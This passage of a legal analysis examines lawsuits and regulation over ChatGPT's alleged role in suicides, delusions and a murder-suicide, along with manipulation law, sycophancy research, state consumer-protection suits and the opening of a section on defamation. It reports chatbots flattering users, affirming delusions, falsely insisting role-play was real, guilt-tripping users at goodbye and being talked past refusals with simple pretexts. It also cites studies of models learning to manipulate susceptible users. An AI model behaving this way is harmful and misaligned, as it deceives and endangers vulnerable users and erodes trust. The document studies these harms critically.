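Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Fortune (2025) reported that four of these users had died by suicide and that the suits alleged OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative. The lawyers who brought these suits asked for coordination, which puts similar suits from different California counties before one judge for pretrial work. Each claimant keeps a separate case and may get a separate trial. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it. San Francisco Superior Court's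 *Order Re* (2026) granted it on February 3 for twelve suits, now called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431).

The lawyers' petition describes eight of the twelve cases. It is partisan, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* points out, but it sets out who the users were and what their lawyers say happened to them.

| User | Age | Alleged harm | Crime alleged as part of a negligence claim |
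|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 16 | Death by suicide | None |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death by suicide | Aiding or encouraging suicide |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death by suicide | Aiding or encouraging suicide; manslaughter |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 (the petition gives both) | Death by suicide | Aiding or encouraging suicide |
| Joseph Ceccanti | 48 | Death by suicide | Aiding or encouraging suicide |
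| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | None |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | None |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions | None |

Only two of these eight users were minors, so age checks and parental controls could not have prevented most of the alleged harm.

The February order paused all twelve suits and barred further challenges to the complaints until a coordination judge took over. This delayed any ruling on whether the allegations support a claim. In June a Canadian mother filed another suit over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a July suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to attempt suicide.

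Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 suits as of December 1, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. He appears not to have ruled on a demurrer or set a trial date by then.

### Claims that depend on intent

If a person had sent Adam the alleged messages, intentional infliction of emotional distress would be a serious claim. The sender would have known that he was a child in despair, and that knowledge counts under comment f of the *Restatement*. But the defendant is OpenAI, whose own conduct was designing, testing and running ChatGPT. The Raines would have to prove that someone at the company deliberately disregarded a high probability of severe distress. A score that no employee read is poor evidence of that. Safety warnings that executives read and overruled before the launch would be better evidence, although they concerned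 users in general and not Adam.

The parents' own distress would not meet the tort's requirements either. When outrageous conduct is directed at someone else, section 46 generally lets close relatives recover only if they were present, and the Raines discovered the conversations after their son's death. They did not bring a claim for their own distress, and Judge Conway dismissed a similar one in *Garcia*.

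OpenAI could argue that the First Amendment requires the Raines to prove incitement, as the California Court of Appeal required in *Olivia N.* and *McCollum*. The Raines would almost certainly fail, since nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted Adam to die. Only the messages from his last hours might be close enough to his death to satisfy the imminence requirement. Suicide is also not a crime in California, so a court might hold that it isn't "lawless action."

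In California, it is a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person to commit suicide. Four of the other families suing OpenAI rely on this statute through negligence per se, a rule that presumes carelessness if the defendant broke a law meant to prevent that kind of injury. They would still have to prove that OpenAI broke the law. Under *McCollum*, that requires a specific intent that the person die and direct participation in the death. ChatGPT exchanged messages directly with the users, but software cannot commit a crime, and the employees who could have committed one took no part in the conversations.

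The Shamblin family also alleges involuntary manslaughter, for which California requires criminal negligence, meaning a gross lack of care. The claim resembles the case against Michelle Carter in Massachusetts, and it fits a corporate defendant better because it doesn't require that anyone at the company wanted the death. The family would still have to show more than the ordinary carelessness that a negligence claim requires.

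The Minnesota decision in *Melchert-Dinkel* protected encouragement of suicide but not practical assistance. If the First Amendment applies to ChatGPT's replies, this reasoning suggests that the Raines' best evidence is the alleged answers to Adam's technical questions, even if a jury would find the sympathetic replies about death more disturbing.

### Negligence and product liability

A negligence claim can succeed even if no one at OpenAI wished Adam harm or knew who he was. OpenAI's duty to Adam will probably depend on whether it only failed to rescue him, like the pastors in *Nally*, or helped to endanger him, like the radio station in *Weirum*. The Raines therefore emphasize what OpenAI built into the chatbot, including a memory for personal details, a humanlike and flattering manner, and the instruction to keep talking.

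If the court finds a duty on that basis, Adam's decision to end his life would not necessarily break the chain of causation. Under section 449 of the second *Restatement*, if a defendant's conduct was negligent because a later act was likely, that act does not excuse the defendant.

As evidence that OpenAI breached its duty, the complaint cites ChatGPT's refusal to provide the full text of copyrighted books. This shows only that OpenAI was technically able to make ChatGPT refuse to discuss suicide. A jury would also have to decide whether a reasonable company would cut off a suicidal teenager, and it would need to hear from clinicians as well as engineers.

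Under strict product liability, the family does not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Their theory, as Ayanian describes it, is that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Under California's second test for design defects, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps claimants a great deal when the manufacturer has most of the evidence. California also lets claimants use safety improvements made after an injury as evidence of a defect, but not as evidence of negligence. OpenAI has announced several such improvements since Adam died.

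OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and strict product liability does not apply to services. If Judge Schulman agrees, the Raines would lose their two strict-liability claims but could continue to sue for negligence.

A failure-to-warn claim also depends on which danger the company knew about, and the risk that users will harm themselves differs from the risk that they will harm others. This distinction mattered in a federal suit over a killing by Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the suit in favor of the California proceeding. Daily Journal (2026) reported that he refused in April 2026 because he had "substantial doubt" that the state cases would resolve every issue.

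### How chatbots respond to suicidal users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to the plaintiffs' petition, so the estimate implies over a million people every week. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. Some of those people may have been writing about a past crisis or had no real intention of acting.

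The estimate makes it hard to describe a suicidal user as an unforeseeable exception. In *James v. Meow Media* the game companies could say that hardly any players commit murder, whereas OpenAI has published a figure for the risk. But it published that figure six months after Adam died, so the Raines will need its internal documents to show what the company knew before his death. The timing favors the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, because by then OpenAI had published both the estimate and its plans for dealing with the problem.

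OpenAI's October announcement also reported that an updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote the standard, chose unusually hard cases and graded the answers automatically, so the remaining 9% is not a failure rate for ordinary use. The improvement suggests that a safer design was feasible, at least by late 2025. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies in sensitive conversations, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which could make it hard for an expert witness to say exactly what a reasonable chatbot would have written.

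Ryan McBain, of the research organization RAND, and his colleagues tested three chatbots in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025). Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide by how much risk a direct answer would pose. The researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered any question in the highest-risk group, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those in the lowest-risk group. For questions between these groups, the chatbots did not reliably distinguish more dangerous questions from less dangerous ones.

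That result partly supports OpenAI, since the safeguard held for the most obviously dangerous questions. But as Fortune (2025) noted, the researchers asked isolated questions rather than holding back-and-forth conversations. Another test that summer came closer to OpenAI's account of how Adam behaved. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, had researchers pose as 13-year-olds and ask ChatGPT about self-harm, drugs and eating disorders. A simple pretext often got them past a refusal, and when they repeated their questions on a large scale, they classified more than half of 1,200 replies as harmful. If a safeguard is that easy to evade, we can't infer much about whether the company took enough care from the fact that a teenager evaded it.

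Neither study reproduced anything like Adam's seven months of conversations. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This admission is probably more useful to the Raines than either study. But it also came after Adam's death, so they must show that OpenAI knew of the weakness earlier or should have found it.

### Proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death

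Harm is foreseeable because so many users are suicidal, but their large number also makes causation harder to prove. Worldwide, about nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 63,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have discussed their plans with it shortly before they died. A disturbing transcript is therefore not enough to show that the person would otherwise have lived.

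If talking to a chatbot raised suicidal users' risk of death by 20%, there would be 120 deaths for every 100 that would have happened anyway. The chatbot would have caused 20 of them, but the chance that it caused any given death would be only 20 in 120, or about 17%, far below the "more likely than not" standard. If R is the risk with the chatbot divided by the risk without it, that chance is (R − 1)/R, which exceeds 50% only when R is greater than 2. With only statistical evidence, every family would therefore lose its case, including the families of the 20 people whose deaths the chatbot caused.

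R can't be estimated reliably from the studies described above, because they measured replies, not deaths. R is also an average. If chatbots comfort most suicidal users but endanger a few, R might be below 1 for users as a whole, and some families would still have a good legal case.

Families therefore need evidence about the individual, which a transcript can provide and a song or film cannot. The Raines allege that Adam considered letting his family discover his plans and that ChatGPT's reply discouraged him. If a jury believes that, it can infer that his parents would otherwise have had a chance to intervene. This is a more specific causal argument than the claim that months of conversation darkened his outlook. But OpenAI can argue that he would have found the practical information elsewhere.

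The Habib suit is stronger than the suit over Adam's death on prior mental health, but weaker on how ChatGPT caused the death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If that is true, OpenAI cannot attribute his death to a long-standing condition, as it does with Adam's. But the family claims that philosophical conversations over about three months persuaded him that life was suffering, which resembles the gradual influence that failed to persuade the judges in *James*. The complaint also alleges that he told ChatGPT in late March that he was thinking about suicide, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. This allegation is more specific, but it depends on a duty to intervene.

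The suits that eight state attorneys general filed in October 2026 mostly avoid this problem. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. A state can usually prove deception by showing that a company misled consumers, without proving what caused any one death. But winning such a case would not compensate the Raines.

### Would liability make chatbots refuse to talk?

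OpenAI could reduce its legal risk by having ChatGPT end any conversation that mentions suicide. The judges in *Nally* worried that liability would make human counselors withdraw in a similar way. A chatbot company has even more reason to withdraw, because it earns little from any one distressed user and could owe millions if that user dies.

Companies show some signs of already doing this. In September 2025, three weeks after the Raines sued, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even for creative writing. Two months later Character Technologies stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators and legislators were pressing both companies at the time, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason. McBain and colleagues also found that Gemini was much less likely than ChatGPT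 to give direct answers, even to low-risk questions about basic statistics.

It is less clear how much users lose when a chatbot refuses to talk. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The study had no comparison group, and a survey cannot reach anyone who died, so it shows that some users feel helped but not that the chatbot prevents more deaths than it causes. Research on conversations between people gives some indirect support for talking with suicidal users. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (2014), and none found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts from asking.

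Ateev Mehrotra, a physician who worked on the RAND study, criticized chatbots for doing too little. He told reporters that doctors must intervene when a patient is at high risk, and can even have the patient held, while chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person" by recommending a hotline. If he is right, refusing to answer and giving a hotline number protects the company more than the user.

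In their complaint, the Raines are ambivalent about whether a chatbot should refuse to discuss suicide. They fault OpenAI for abandoning outright refusals, but they also say that a trusted person might have responded to Adam with concern and encouraged him to get professional help. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the subject cannot do much of that. Elsewhere they say that a reasonable system would have suggested help, alerted the authorities and ended the discussion.

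Alerting the authorities would also create problems at this scale. The complaint cites an OpenAI claim that its moderation software can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Suppose the software caught 99.8% of the 1.05 million weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of everyone else. It would flag about 1.05 million people correctly and about 1.4 million wrongly. If OpenAI called the police about all of them, most visits would be to people who were not in danger. But Adam's conversations allegedly produced hundreds of flags over several months, and a company could reserve human review for patterns like that.

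Courts could also limit the chilling effect by treating conversation and practical help differently. A rule that made companies liable for carelessly giving a suicidal user information about methods would still let a chatbot listen, ask questions and urge the user to tell someone. The rule would make chatbots less useful to some other users, such as novelists and toxicologists who ask about methods, but they would lose much less than if chatbots refused to discuss suicide at all. It would do little for the Habib family, whose complaint is mainly about ideas rather than methods.

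## When does a chatbot's influence become unlawful manipulation?

Many people would say that the Habib family's account describes manipulation, but American law has no general tort of manipulation. Someone whom a chatbot has flattered, frightened or worn down into a bad decision has to rely on doctrines that courts and legislatures developed for narrower problems, mostly unfair bargains and false advertising. Preachers, salespeople and friends also appeal to emotion, and a court that could award damages for unfair influence in general would have to judge whether their appeals were unfair too.

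### The nearest American doctrines

Fraud requires a knowingly false statement of material fact and a loss from relying on it. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI describes something close to this. ChatGPT allegedly told Allan Brooks, whose own suit is among the coordinated California cases, that he was on the verge of a great mathematical discovery and would need the paid version to work on it. He upgraded immediately. The discovery was imaginary, so he had relied on a false statement and lost at least the subscription fee. But someone must also have known that the statement was false, and nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI had read it. Much flattery wouldn't even count as a statement of fact, because "that's a brilliant idea" is an opinion.

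Section 177 of the second *Restatement of Contracts* defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies trusting them not to act against that person's welfare. It doesn't require a lie. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California teacher had been arrested and had gone about 40 hours without sleep when two school officials came to his apartment and told him to resign at once or face suspension and publicity. He resigned, and the criminal charges were later dismissed. An appeals court let him sue to undo the resignation and listed signs of excessive persuasion, such as an unusual time or place, a demand to finish immediately and the absence of anyone to advise the weaker party.

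Some of those signs would describe a chatbot talking with a lonely user at three in the morning, but the legal remedy is limited. A court that finds undue influence can normally cancel a contract, gift or will, so Brooks might recover his subscription fee, but a bereaved family has no transaction to cancel. California also lets people aged 65 and over claim damages from someone who takes their property by undue influence, though that law too protects only property.

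Consumer protection law is broader. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices, and the states have similar laws. Under the usual tests, which Florida's complaint sets out, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Neither test requires an intent to deceive. However, the Federal Trade Commission's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so upsetting users would not usually be enough to make a chatbot's conduct unfair. The injury usually has to involve money, health or safety.

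Since January 2026, a Texas statute headed "Manipulation of Human Behavior" has prohibited anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Yet when the Texas attorney general sued OpenAI over these harms in October, the petition had only two counts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). One was under the state's deceptive practices law and the other under its law on children's online safety. The attorney general probably left out the manipulation statute because it requires intent, and it would be very hard to prove that OpenAI wanted its users to hurt anyone.

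California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is software if a reasonable person might think it was human. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier draft would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals to keep people talking, but the legislature dropped that provision.

### The European ban

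Article 5 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to prohibiting manipulation itself. It has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the article, but they do not bind courts.

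The ban first requires a technique that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The Commission reads "purposefully" more loosely than the intent requirement in Texas, as covering techniques that objectively aim to undermine someone's free choice. A system can learn such techniques by itself, for instance by exploiting training that rewards it for human approval. On this reading, a company could break the ban even if nobody there planned to manipulate users.

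Second, the technique must have the aim or effect of **materially distorting behavior**, which means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission takes this idea from EU consumer law, where slight influence is not enough. Proving what someone would otherwise have decided is about as hard as proving causation in a tort case, although the regulator can rely on the technique's effect on people in general.

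The last requirement is **significant harm**, which must have happened or be reasonably likely. It can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can fall on someone other than the user. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One of its examples is a companion app that uses human-like emotional cues to make people dependent, creating a risk of suicidal behavior. In another example, the ban doesn't apply to a chatbot that covertly steers smokers toward quitting, even if quitting is unpleasant, because no significant harm is likely.

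A separate paragraph of Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It applies regardless of the technique used but keeps the requirements of distorted behaviour and significant harm. Loneliness and grief are not on the list, though a long-term mental illness can count as a disability.

The Act does not itself give an injured user a claim for damages. Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code lets people sue over the breach of a statute meant to protect them, but it is unsettled whether Article 5 is such a statute.

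| Rule | What makes influence wrongful | Is intent needed? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A false statement of material fact that the victim relies on | Yes | Damages for the loss |
| Undue influence | Unfair persuasion by someone dominant or trusted | No intent to deceive | The contract, gift or will can be undone |
| Deceptive practice | A claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | No | Court orders and penalties; in many states, private claims too |
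| Unfair practice | Substantial, unavoidable injury that benefits do not outweigh | No | The same |
| Texas manipulation statute | An AI system aimed at encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | Yes | Penalties sought by the state |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | A manipulative technique that distorts behavior and causes significant harm, or is likely to | No, if it has that effect | Fines |

### How training can produce flattery

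Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It can develop without anyone intending it, because fine-tuning on people's ratings makes highly rated answers more likely. If people tend to like being told they are right, the model will learn to agree with them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found evidence of this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In a large set of such ratings, whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

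In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users, a few of whom would reward harmful replies. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, a model could learn to recognize and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. This shows why a company can't establish that it took reasonable care by testing only how its chatbot treats typical users. The result doesn't show that any commercial chatbot does this, because the users were simulated and the models were small.

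OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because of sycophancy, after users posted examples of absurd praise. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and launched the update anyway.

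This account makes intent harder to prove and negligence easier to prove. Florida's complaint calls sycophancy a "feature" designed to manipulate users into deeper conversations, but OpenAI's withdrawal of the update within days weakens that claim. However, OpenAI had released the update despite a warning from its own testers. After publishing this account in May 2025, it could no longer argue that it had no reason to foresee the problem.

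### Experiments on flattery and attachment

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 leading models with people and found the models approved of users' actions about 50% more often. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, about 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Those who used the flattering chatbot were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers measured intentions right after a single conversation, so they could not tell whether participants went on to behave differently. For a lawyer, the preference matters as much as the effect, because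 a company that follows its users' ratings will move toward the version that serves them worse.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, reports that chatbots on six popular companion apps responded to 37% of 1,200 farewells with tactics such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. One of the six apps never did this, so the behavior is avoidable. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and many recognized the tactics as manipulative. The experiments are good evidence that the tactics change behavior but weak evidence of harm, because the harm in them was a slightly longer chat.

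Florida's complaint relies on a third study to claim that ChatGPT makes people lonely and dependent. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks, and those who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on it more. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different conversation topics, but participants decided how long to talk. People who were already lonely may have talked more, so the finding would not prove that ChatGPT injured anyone.

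The complaint also cites counts from real conversations. A former OpenAI safety researcher found that ChatGPT had agreed with Allan Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%, but this was one extreme case. The *Washington Post* examined 47,000 conversations and found that ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correct answer is often yes and the newspaper used conversations that users had chosen to share.

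### The Soelberg suits

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut in August 2025 and then killed himself. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT. Both estates have sued OpenAI, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court in San Francisco in December 2025, and Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court there later that month. Both plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's paranoid beliefs, including that his mother was a threat to him.

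Both suits allege defective and negligent design, failure to warn, unfair competition and wrongful death, the same kinds of claim that the Raines brought. Neither includes a claim called manipulation. A fraud claim would fail because no one at OpenAI knew what ChatGPT was telling Soelberg.

On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit. OpenAI had relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, which allows federal courts to defer to parallel state proceedings in exceptional circumstances, and Seeborg accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law. Courthouse News quotes him as saying that proving ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with proving that it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. The state case might therefore leave part of the federal one unresolved.

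Seeborg ruled only that the federal suit did not have to wait. He did not consider whether ChatGPT was defective, whether OpenAI owed a duty of care to either person who died, or whether the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's messages to Soelberg.

The two estates have different problems. Adams never used ChatGPT, so OpenAI cannot say that she misused it or accepted its terms. But her estate has to overcome the courts' reluctance to blame anyone except the killer for a killing, which is why the parents lost in *James v. Meow Media*. Soelberg's estate represents the user himself, and OpenAI can argue that a man who committed murder should not recover for its consequences, or that his illness would have led to the same result. In the complaint, Lyons alleges that ChatGPT created a delusional world that Soelberg "was more than ready to believe". This makes him sound vulnerable, but it also suggests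 that much of the danger existed before he used ChatGPT.

Sycophancy makes this causal question unusually difficult because the chatbot mostly strengthens beliefs the user already holds, rather than introducing a false belief as a fraudster does. The estates will need to show that without ChatGPT's agreement, Soelberg would probably have doubted his suspicions, or at least not acted on them. The transcripts may help the estates if they show the chatbot adding details of its own or dismissing doubts he expressed.

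### The locked account

On the same day as the Soelberg ruling, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man off ChatGPT. His former girlfriend, who is suing anonymously, says that GPT-4o fed his delusions about her and generated false clinical reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous. He allegedly sent the reports to her family, friends and colleagues. She also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to send her death threats (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

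Judge Harold Kahn's temporary order required OpenAI to keep the account locked until May 6, when the court was to consider a longer injunction. OpenAI also had to give the woman's lawyers the man's chat logs by April 17. The burden was modest because OpenAI had already suspended the account on April 8, the day before she sued. The order did not hold OpenAI liable. A judge who grants such an order has to make a quick prediction about the case and weigh the harm each side might suffer in the meantime. In this case, the woman said she was in immediate danger, and OpenAI would lose one customer.

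The allegations about notice could matter more than the order. In August 2025, OpenAI's software allegedly flagged and deactivated the man's account over conversations about mass-casualty weapons. The next day, a safety team member reviewed the account, which contained the names of people he was targeting, and restored it, treating the deactivation as a mistake. The woman says she also sent OpenAI an abuse report and it took no action. If this is true, an employee made a decision about this particular user with the evidence available. In the Raines' case, by contrast, the known flags came from software, and it is unclear whether anyone read them.

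This also makes the woman's case depend less on manipulation. She needs to prove only that OpenAI owed her a duty once it had been warned and that it carelessly let the man continue, not that ChatGPT overcame his will. OpenAI can still argue, as it does in the Florida State University suits, that it has no duty to protect strangers from its users. But the judges in *James* thought that knowledge of a particular dangerous person could create such a duty.

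### The states' suits against OpenAI

The attorneys general have mostly avoided these difficulties by suing OpenAI over its own statements. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on October 14, and Texas sued on October 23. The October 14 suits challenge OpenAI's safety claims and also accuse it of falsely calling its products reliable, as Bernard and Hendrix explain. The states present sycophancy and imitated emotion mainly as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent.

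Suing a chatbot company for deceptive advertising has several legal advantages for a state. The company is plainly the speaker, since it chose the advertisements and can't say that nobody wrote them. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising. The state also avoids the problem of causation and doesn't have to show that any particular chatbot reply was wrongful.

The states still have to identify statements specific enough to be false. Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI as calling safety "core to our mission", which a court may treat as puffery, meaning vague self-praise that no reasonable person relies on. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* quotes an advertisement telling parents that ChatGPT has "always-on teen safety protections", a claim that is much easier to check. Florida also objects that advertisements showing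 ChatGPT running a farm or a tamale business did not mention its errors. OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes, but a parent who has only seen the advertisement may not have read it.

Florida's unfairness claim is harder to prove than its deception claim, because the state has to show substantial injury and weigh it against the benefits to the millions of Floridians who use ChatGPT without trouble. The state also alleges negligence, where it will face the same arguments about duty and causation as the families.

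Florida law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation can be willful even if the company didn't know its conduct was unfair or deceptive but should have. If a court counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the maximum would be $10 billion. Courts have wide discretion in counting violations and setting penalties, so the final amount could be far smaller.

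Florida and Texas are seeking more than money. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida has also asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Texas wants a court-appointed evaluator to approve new models. The deception claims alone could justify ordering OpenAI to stop calling ChatGPT safe, but a court would need much stronger reasons to supervise the company's research.

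Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that the states sued separately so that each could use its own consumer law and, as Nebraska's attorney general put it, have Nebraska parents on a Nebraska jury. Another reason was impatience with Congress. A long sentence in the Texas attorney general's press release, listing harms ranging from mass shootings to lost critical thinking, nearly matches one in Florida's complaint word for word. Klibanoff notes that the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, was running for the U.S. Senate with financial support from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. That is a reason to read the petition carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the advertisements were misleading.

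OpenAI responded to the eight suits that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted rules for the whole industry. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the alleged incidents may date from before then, but also that the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. The new version matters most to the requests for injunctions, which concern future conduct, and does not affect whether earlier advertisements were true.

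No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI deceived anyone. The decision so far in OpenAI's dispute with Florida concerns where to hold the case. In September, a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

### Persuasion, warmth and role-play

A law against manipulation would need to leave ordinary persuasion alone, and the strength of the influence is a poor test for telling the two apart. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. That is a substantial change, but the chatbot achieved it by giving people evidence, and hardly anyone would want a court to forbid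 it.

Many philosophers and lawyers define manipulation by how it works. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that it is hidden influence that exploits people's weaknesses. The European Commission similarly treats openness as a mark of lawful persuasion. Defining manipulation as hidden fits subliminal techniques well, but it doesn't fit the companion apps that made users feel guilty for leaving, because many people in the experiments saw what the chatbot was doing and some of them still stayed.

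Florida alleges in its complaint that OpenAI deceives consumers by having ChatGPT use first-person pronouns and emotional language, which falsely suggest human characteristics. Taken literally, this would make almost every chatbot deceptive, including one that says "I'm sorry to hear that" below a notice that it is an AI. Most adults are not misled by such a phrase, just as they are not misled by a recorded message thanking them for their patience. The argument is more persuasive for children, because deception law considers how a practice affects the group it is aimed at.

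Role-play is harder to judge because the user has often asked for the falsehood. Someone who asks a chatbot to play a jealous lover can't complain that the jealousy wasn't real. But that consent doesn't cover a false answer when the user sincerely asks whether the story is real. According to Florida's complaint, Allan Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was only role-playing, and it assured him that his discovery was real. In Megan Garcia's case, the judge let a deceptive practices claim proceed partly because some characters had allegedly insisted that they were real people. Courts can apply this distinction without a theory of manipulation, because such answers are false. A chatbot will sometimes misjudge whether a question is part of the story, but a company can design it to step out of character when that is unclear.

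A company may also use true or merely affectionate words to keep people talking when it would be better for them to stop. The best evidence against it would probably be its own records, since companies routinely compare versions of a product to see which one people use more. If a company learned that goodbye messages that made users feel guilty kept distressed teenagers online at night, and retained the messages for that reason, a state would have a reasonable unfairness case, provided it could prove substantial injury. User preference would be a weak defense, since the people in Cheng's experiment liked the chatbot that made them less willing to end a quarrel.

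## When is a chatbot's false statement defamation?

A chatbot can defame someone who has never used it, because defamation concerns what it tells other people about the claimant. The claimant may not find out until, for example, a customer cancels an order. In the suits over suicide and delusion, by contrast, the chatbot's words harmed the user, or the user went on to attack someone else.

Under section 558 of the second *Restatement of Torts*, the claimant must prove a false and defamatory statement about them, publication to at least one other person without a legal privilege, and at least negligence. The claimant must also prove a resulting loss, unless courts presume that kind of statement to be harmful, in which case it is called defamation per se. The usual example is a false accusation of a serious crime, and most of the chatbot suits involve one. Mere insults, such as calling someone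 an idiot, don't count as defamation because they can't be proved false.

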